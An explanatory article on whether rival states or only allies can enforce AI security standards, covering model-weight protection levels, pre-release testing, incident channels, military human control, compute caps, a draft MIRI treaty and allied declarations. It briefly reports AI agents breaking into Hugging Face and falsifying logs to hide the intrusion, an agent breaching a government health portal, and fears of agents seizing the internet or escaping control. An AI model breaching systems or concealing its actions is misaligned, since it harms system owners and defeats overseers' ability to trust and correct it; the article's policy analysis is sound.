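# Enforceable AI security standards between rival states and among allies

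## What it means to enforce an AI security standard between states

An artificial intelligence (AI) security standard is a requirement for how people protect, test, report on or use AI systems, meant to prevent theft, sabotage, misuse or dangerous failure. Companies adopt such standards for themselves, and governments write some of them into domestic law. Since 2023 the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, have also discussed rules that would apply to both. People disagree about whether strategic rivals could make each other follow such rules or only allies can.

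Inside a country, regulators, police and courts make people comply, but nobody has that authority over a great power. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto UN Security Council action to enforce a judgment. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, and neither country has joined it. When Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they jointly declared that this court must respect the limits of its authority, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a Russian state account of the meeting. A great power that stands to gain from breaking a rule will keep it only if it expects others to notice the breach and expects to lose more than it gains.

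### What the term covers

Engineers usually separate security from safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from deliberate attack. A medical model recommending the wrong dose is a safety problem, while someone stealing a copy of the model is a security problem.

An accident in one country can look like an attack from another. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No foreign government ordered either intrusion, but the owner of a breached system cannot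 know that at first, so standards between states have to cover some unintended failures.

The laws of war are separate from AI security standards. They apply in armed conflict and govern whom and what armed forces may attack, whatever weapon they use. AI security standards apply mostly in peacetime and concern the system itself, including who can copy it, who has tested it, and what it may do without a person's approval. Both can apply to military decisions, but a commander could obey a rule on human control and still commit a war crime by personally ordering a strike on a hospital.

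### Voluntary, binding and enforceable rules

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break any law.

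A binding rule is one that a state accepts as a legal obligation, whether or not anyone can make the state keep it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe, binds those that ratify it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described the convention as legally enforceable but noted in the same passage that it lacks a robust mechanism for compliance reporting and enforcement. People often use "binding" and "enforceable" interchangeably in this way, which obscures the harder problem of making states comply.

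A rule is enforceable if a breach is likely to be detected and to leave the violator worse off. The nearest example in AI is domestic law, under which an American company that ships a restricted chip to China without a licence risks fines, prosecution and the loss of future licences. Smugglers still get some chips through, so this enforcement is only partial. The penalties also fall on the seller. The US government can punish Nvidia under American law but has no comparable power over the Chinese government.

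### Five kinds of standard

Governments and researchers have discussed five kinds of standard. A breach looks very different in each, and so do the incentives to commit one.

| Standard | What a state would have to do | Who gains from a breach | How visible a breach is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Make its developers guard their models against theft, to an agreed level | The developer saves time and money; the thief gets the model | Low: weak defences and successful thefts both tend to stay hidden |
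| Testing before release | Make developers run agreed tests and hold back models that fail | The developer that ships first, and its home economy | Mixed: everyone sees a release, few see the tests |
| Notifying incidents | Collect reports from its own companies and pass on the serious ones | The state that keeps an embarrassing or revealing failure to itself | High if the damage crosses a border, low if it stays at home |
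| Keeping humans in command of military decisions | Require a person to approve major military actions | The force that reacts faster | Very low, perhaps until a war |
| Limiting training or computing power | Cap the chips that developers may use, or the size of training runs | The state that ends up with the stronger model | Mixed: a large data centre is hard to hide, the work inside it is easy to hide |

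Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training, and running the model is cheap by comparison. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard for protecting weights serves no purpose for a model whose developer has already published its weights for anyone to download.

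The United States and China have each begun domestic work on testing AI models before release. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab and the organisation Concordia have a framework that requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for such tests. Exchanging methods would not oblige either country to the other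 to carry out tests.

A testing rule tied to release would also miss models that developers use only internally. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that as AI takes over AI research, the best models will generate more economic value through use inside the laboratory than through selling access to customers. A developer could then gain most from a model that it never releases and so never has to test.

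Incident notification has advanced further than the other kinds in US–China diplomacy. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that both governments confirmed the plan for a channel after their September summit. The White House document did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident would trigger it, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without domestic reporting, a government could fail to notify its rival of an incident because it did not know about it, and the rival would have trouble telling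 ignorance from concealment.

The rule on military decisions exists in two versions. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Two years later Bessent said that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that neither side should launch any major military operation without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains that agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*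 (2026), says that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military rule. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

States would be tempted to cheat on this rule to gain speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would follow the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose, and an outside observer could not distinguish this from real review.

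Compute means the specialised chips, and the processing done on them, needed to train and run large models. The United States and China have no agreement to limit it. Trump announced in November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or how they would apply. A cap on compute would directly affect who leads in AI, so a state would probably gain more by cheating on one than on any of the other four. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and a government that thinks this way will assume that its rival has the same motive to cheat. A cap that counted only the chips on a country's own soil would also miss the computing power its developers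 rent abroad. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November to cover overseas data centres where, according to AsiaOne, Chinese companies can rent computing power.

### The rival as the threat

Weight protection has a difficulty that the other four kinds largely lack, and RAND's scale of security levels makes it plain. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five levels by the attacker that a system can probably stop:

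- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of the sort that the top states can run more than 100 times a year.
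- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system has all the protections of SL3. RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and putting them into a treaty would be a use RAND did not intend.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows for certain how secure they are. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave an estimate but said the answer is "not publicly stated anywhere", and mentioned that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading laboratories, published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. In it, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state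 of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but find that current commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections it requires. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) doubts that private firms can reach SL5 without government facilities and authority, partly because the company pays for each extra layer of protection while most of the benefit goes to the public.

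SL4 and SL5 are defined by protection against attacks by states. The most obvious such state is China for an American laboratory and the United States for a Chinese one. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. An agreement between the two countries to protect weights at SL5 would differ from most arms agreements, in which each side wants the other to comply. Each country would be promising to shut out the other's spies, and each would have an intelligence service that hoped the other country would fail.

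Checking compliance has the same problem. The draft SL5 standard keeps the most sensitive systems on a network with no outside connection, in rooms that only people who have passed the strictest vetting may enter unescorted. Those rules exist to keep out people like an inspector from the rival state. (Whether technical methods can get around this is a question for later.) Waiting for evidence of theft would not help much either, since most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND.

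Spies also want information that is not in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods and design know-how behind a model, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

States largely don't need a treaty to reach SL4 and SL5, because they already have strong reasons to protect their own secrets from foreign spies. An international rule adds more where a theft would hurt countries other than the victim.

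### Where the rivals' interests meet

Theft by criminals or terrorists is the clearest case. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring and use it against targets in any country. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a ransomware gang gets hold of a leading model, whichever country built it. Both governments seem to recognize this. Arab 48 reports that Bessent said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed a mechanism for communicating about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The Los Angeles Times traced the revival of talks in May to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented ability to break into computer systems.

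This shared interest corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. The fit is imperfect because SL3 also covers insiders, whom an intelligence service could recruit, so a state that raised its defences to SL3 would make its rival's spying somewhat harder too. Working together also carries risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how far joint research could expose sensitive information, advance dangerous capabilities or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Still, two governments could each undertake to keep criminals out without showing the other how, which makes SL3 a more plausible common standard for rivals than SL5.

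People disagree about how far such shared interests can support an agreement. Some think that rivals can bind each other, at least on the dangers that both fear. Others think that only allies can enforce common standards, and the United States is already building such a group. It has agreed with eight partners to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks against risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). And some argue that where nobody can enforce a rule, governments should limit deployment by keeping AI out of certain functions, or restricting its access and autonomy there, whatever their rivals do.

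## The case that rivals can bind each other

People who think the United States and China could bind each other mostly accept that the two will keep distrusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with "shared warning signs and enforceable brakes" and argues that it would not require trust, only enough confidence on each side that the other was holding back too.

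The case has four premises. Some dangers from AI cross borders and would hurt both rivals. Neither can remove those dangers alone. Enemies have kept binding agreements before. People can build the checks an agreement would need.

### Dangers that neither side can remove alone

GCSP lists four dangers that recur in policy documents from Washington, Beijing and other capitals: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. So officials on both sides seem to fear the same things. It is less clear whether they would accept obligations to each other, since the testing and reporting rules that GCSP cites are domestic.

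Loss of control matters most to the argument because it changes what a state can expect from cheating. Secretly building extra missiles adds to a state's arsenal, but a state that secretly trains a model it can't control may be the first state the model harms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies any limit would cover.

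*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction whoever built it. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

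Whether this danger outweighs the temptation to race depends on what each government believes. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner would gain, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the other races. In some cases both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.

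A binding agreement with good checks would help most when both sides want to pause, because it could remove the fear of being cheated. It would do much less to restrain a laggard that wants to sprint. In the model, that laggard stops when it starts to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. A bigger advantage for the winner also leaves less room for any agreement. The case for binding rules therefore depends on both governments believing that losing control is a real possibility and that the winner's advantage would be limited.

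Advocates point to arms control to support the premise about past agreements. Scher and colleagues model parts of their text on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, though they acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites the November 2024 understanding between the United States and China on keeping nuclear decisions away from AI. That is a weaker precedent because it probably required neither government to give up anything it wanted.

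The main reason to think the checks are feasible is that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

### A complete treaty design

The MIRI proposal, published in November 2025, shows what an agreement binding rivals would involve. It would stop all countries from building superintelligence until researchers could do so safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI models. Scher and colleagues call their draft text illustrative and their numbers best guesses, and they say they are not experts in international law.

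The treaty would limit training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It has three tiers:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** the treaty prohibits the training run.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** a developer needs approval, inspectors monitor the run, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** a developer can train without approval or monitoring.

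MIRI's upper limit on training compute is very strict by current standards. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all reserve special scrutiny for models trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to GCSP. MIRI would ban training runs a hundred times smaller than that.

The draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its limits apply to training because it would be too late by the time a test confirmed that a model met this definition. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

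**Tracking chips.** Members would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and put any group equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of the inspectors' visits.

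The rule uses 16 chips because a cheat with a hidden cluster that small would need a long time to finish a large run. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, however, so the chip rule would protect the ban on large runs much better than it would protect the approval system for medium ones.

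Scher and colleagues reject voluntary chip registration because neither side would believe the other's count. "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips", they write, and the United States will assume the same of China.

**Restricting research.** A cap on computing power loses its effect as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after five years a developer could use about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to match what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and would not have to report it. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Members would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers. Scher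 and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A better training method could fit in a few pages of notes, so it would be easier to hide than a data centre, which needs a building and a power supply.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members and could add other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks and keep the list of approved training methods. The treaty would also support the two founders' own efforts to check on each other, so neither would have to rely on the technical body's findings.

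**Responding to violations and outsiders.** Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, meant to reduce unnecessary use of these measures.

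These measures suit a coalition of two great powers facing a smaller country. They are less convincing if one of the founders breaks the rules, because the other would have to punish a nuclear-armed rival with its own economic weight and whatever help its allies gave. Either founder could also move fast. Scher and colleagues recognise the danger of breakout, in which a country leaves or breaks an agreement and gains a lasting advantage before others can respond. Dismantling the world's AI chips and chip factories would make a breakout take a decade or more, but the team chose to let the chips keep running because existing AI is valuable, and accepted a shorter warning time.

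MIRI picked the standard that a state would gain most from breaking, and its treaty would have to be much more intrusive than treaties on the other standards. If the United States and China refused it, they might still accept a rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that there was "not yet political will" for the full agreement, and they suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures and adding limits later.

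### What people asked for in 2026

Support for international limits grew in 2026, including inside the companies building the most advanced models. Most of the requests were more modest than headlines made them sound.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Their aim is for governments to be able to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and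 Meta*). Someone could sign the letter without believing that the time to slow down had come, or that a treaty was the way to do it.

Amodei's essay followed in September. Its first step is for companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, and its second is for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third, which concerns China, is for democratic governments to try to work with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", without underestimating how hard it would be to verify compliance.

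The New Indian Express reports that this third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei seems most confident about the first. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make such weapons. The third level is a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

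Amodei only partly advocates binding rivals. Shultz quotes him as saying that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

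Still, Amodei's own figures suggest that he needs Beijing's cooperation more than this implies. He wrote in September that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If MIRI's estimate of a six-month American lead is still roughly right, the United States could not slow down alone for that long and stay ahead. It would have to widen its lead, which is what Amodei wants export controls to do, or get China to slow down as well.

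The Korea Times asks more directly for binding rules. It proposes a slowdown now so that governments have time to set up checks against secret development, independent tests for dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents. Laboratories would first make voluntary pledges to each other, and formal rules with an international enforcement body would follow.

### The positions of Washington and Beijing

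Neither government has accepted a binding limit on AI development. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump dismissed calls to slow down. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. In the Leuven model, that belief corresponds to the largest possible advantage for the winner and the least room for agreement.

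His administration has still negotiated with Beijing. It agreed to the incident channel in September, and Trump announced the "joint guardrails" in November. Washington therefore appears willing to consider narrow joint rules that leave American companies free to race, but too little detail has been published to tell whether any of them would be binding.

American critics of international limits object on grounds of sovereignty as well as speed. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* compares the July letter to the Paris climate agreement. In its account, the United States promised immediate cuts under that agreement, while China promised to let its emissions peak around 2030. It argues that nobody could verify China's compliance with a pacing agreement, so in practice the agreement would slow only the United States.

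MIRI's design addresses part of this. Both countries would face the same numerical limit from the start, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. Scher and colleagues agree with Dossier that a treaty without reliable checks would be worthless, so the dispute is mainly about whether such checks are possible. Even if they are, Dossier's complaint about sovereignty would remain. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would limit American independence, and its supporters have to argue that the added safety is worth it.

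China's official documents are more supportive of international governance, though they do not propose slowing AI development. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and supports discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern it. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 encourages countries to build more computing infrastructure, which is close to the opposite of capping it.

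Chinese state media reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. The Straits Times reports that a Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back China's AI and shut China out of global governance. An editorial in a state-backed tabloid is not a statement of government policy. This one was also responding to a plan that combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both countries. The editorial also accepted one of the main premises of the case for cooperation, warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control".

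China might still see equal limits as unfair. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. If a treaty banned new large training runs but let everyone keep using existing models, the United States would keep its better models and most of the chips to run them on, potentially for decades. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. MIRI's offer of access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses might narrow the gap, but the United States would then have to share an advantage that Trump says he wants to keep.

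### Whether shocks change governments' minds

Supporters of binding rules reply that these positions could change quickly after a frightening incident. AI company leaders have already changed theirs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been a leading advocate of fast development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei cites the same incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

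Governments have moved less. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped restart US–China talks in May, and the incident channel came two months after the Hugging Face attack. But between the attack and the channel, Trump rejected a slowdown, even though he already knew about the attack. The shocks of 2026 seem to have made both governments more willing to talk and to warn each other, but there is no sign yet that they have made either willing to accept a limit on what it builds.

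Public opinion might add pressure, at least in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. But some of the 64 percent may be thinking about jobs or electricity bills, and people who want slower development at home may not want a treaty with China.

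A much worse incident might do more. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect an "AI Chernobyl" that kills people and pushes Trump and Xi into direct negotiations. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris gave the example of a month-long power cut that causes two million deaths. Even if this forecast is right, it only partly helps the case for binding rules. He called a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to approve it, and he said that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today. The two presidents could agree to stop without the Senate, but a later American president could abandon the deal.

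A disaster could also push the two countries apart. If AI agents built by a Chinese company shut down an American power grid, many people in Washington would suspect an attack, and the incident would strengthen the argument for racing.

Waiting for a shock carries another risk for anyone who shares MIRI's fears. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controlling its use as well would require much more invasive measures. Chips will also have spread further by then, and fewer will be needed to train a dangerous model. An incident would have to be serious enough to change minds in both governments and early enough to leave something a treaty could still prevent. Governments would then have little time to design inspections, which is a good reason to start now on the tools that the July letter asks for, even if neither government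 is ready to use them.

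## The case that only allies can enforce common standards

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on the AI it builds. Some people conclude that governments should set standards with their allies instead, because allies already enforce rules on each other in many other fields.

Allies are better placed than rivals to notice each other's breaches. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades under an arrangement called Five Eyes. American and European medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. There is a small precedent in AI, where Anthropic let the British and American AI safety institutes examine a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes published their joint tests in November 2024. An American company would be very unlikely to give a Chinese agency the same access.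 An inspector from an allied country who accidentally learns a secret would also do much less damage than one from a rival country.

Allies can sometimes make a government pay as well. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for defying an order about how it disciplined judges. When Poland refused to pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Most alliances have no such court, but their members still have a lot to lose. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need. If a country let a leading model leak, its partners might stop selling it chips or keeping their models in its data centres.

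### Why an agreement with China looks out of reach

People who say that only allies can enforce standards also have to show that rivals can't. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through an international agreement, because it can regulate them at home whenever it likes and at present prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China, it argues, cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It concludes that enforceable agreements are "politically untenable for both countries at present".

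The American half of this argument is incomplete. Congress can restrain OpenAI without a treaty, but a treaty would also restrain a laboratory in Hangzhou, which Congress cannot do. The Chinese half holds only for rules that nobody can check without seeing weights or training processes. Chip counts and incident reports may be checkable without that access. Even so, both halves fit how the two governments behaved in 2026. The incident channel they agreed on in September has no known provision for checks or penalties.

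Chatham House supports the claim that rivals can't enforce common standards now, but gives little support to the claim that allies can. It finds that the EU has moved away from safety and towards competitiveness, that developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about governing it, and that allies, like rivals, disagree over basic facts. It suggests that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

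In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, developing quickly, and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer its benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than competing. This plan for winning the race included no common security standard. By September 2026, he also wanted democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments where possible, though he still supported chip controls.

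### The San Francisco Declaration

Washington has built a coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its seven founding signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, justified it by saying that "our security is inseparable from our technological edge". He also welcomed Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so Pax Silica is not the coalition of democracies that Amodei had in mind.

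Pax Silica's founding text creates no obligations. The copy published by the Lithuanian government, *Pax Silica Declaration*, relies on phrases such as "we recognize", "we intend" and "we seek". That probably made it easy to join. The EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

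On 15 November 2026, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The United States signed with nine partners, which were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

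Two definitions make up most of the declaration. The first covers "sensitive technologies", meaning goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. A technology qualifies if hostile actors who stole or acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. It also qualifies if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' economic or national security. The second definition covers critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks.

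Model weights would almost certainly count as sensitive technology, although the text does not mention them. But the definition leaves a lot to each government's judgement. It lists neither the technologies nor the hostile actors, and "undue economic leverage" could apply to almost any successful export industry. It also sets no level of protection comparable to RAND's SL3 or SL5, so an inspector could use it to decide what a country should guard but not whether the country was guarding it well enough.

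The word "shall" does not appear in the declaration. The signatories "affirm" that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor", and they are "resolved" to establish working groups, which is the nearest they come to promising anything specific. The five groups appear only in the State Department's introduction, which calls them "proposed":

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- use of AI in key sectors
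- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- AI security and resilience

Officials at the signing also discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The fifth group is the natural place to write a standard for protecting model weights. For now, a signatory would not break any promise if its laboratories left their models unguarded. The signatories also have no common control list and no legally binding export regime, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

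In one clause, the signatories do reaffirm the importance of cooperating "on the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" leaves each government to enforce its own rules, with some help from its allies.

### Common tests

Allies have done more practical work on testing. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to work towards consensus on some safety practices, particularly the safety frameworks that companies had promised to write.

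The members gave themselves a more modest job in their mission statement, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They "intend" to cooperate on research and testing "in line with our mandates". In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from their name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, said the change reflected the network's evolving priorities.

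The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it is for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and how to record settings and scoring so others can compare results. An agreed pass mark would mean little without this work, because two institutes could test the same model for the same danger and get different results if one tried harder to draw out the dangerous ability. But the network has set no pass mark, and it cannot make a developer submit a model or hold one back.

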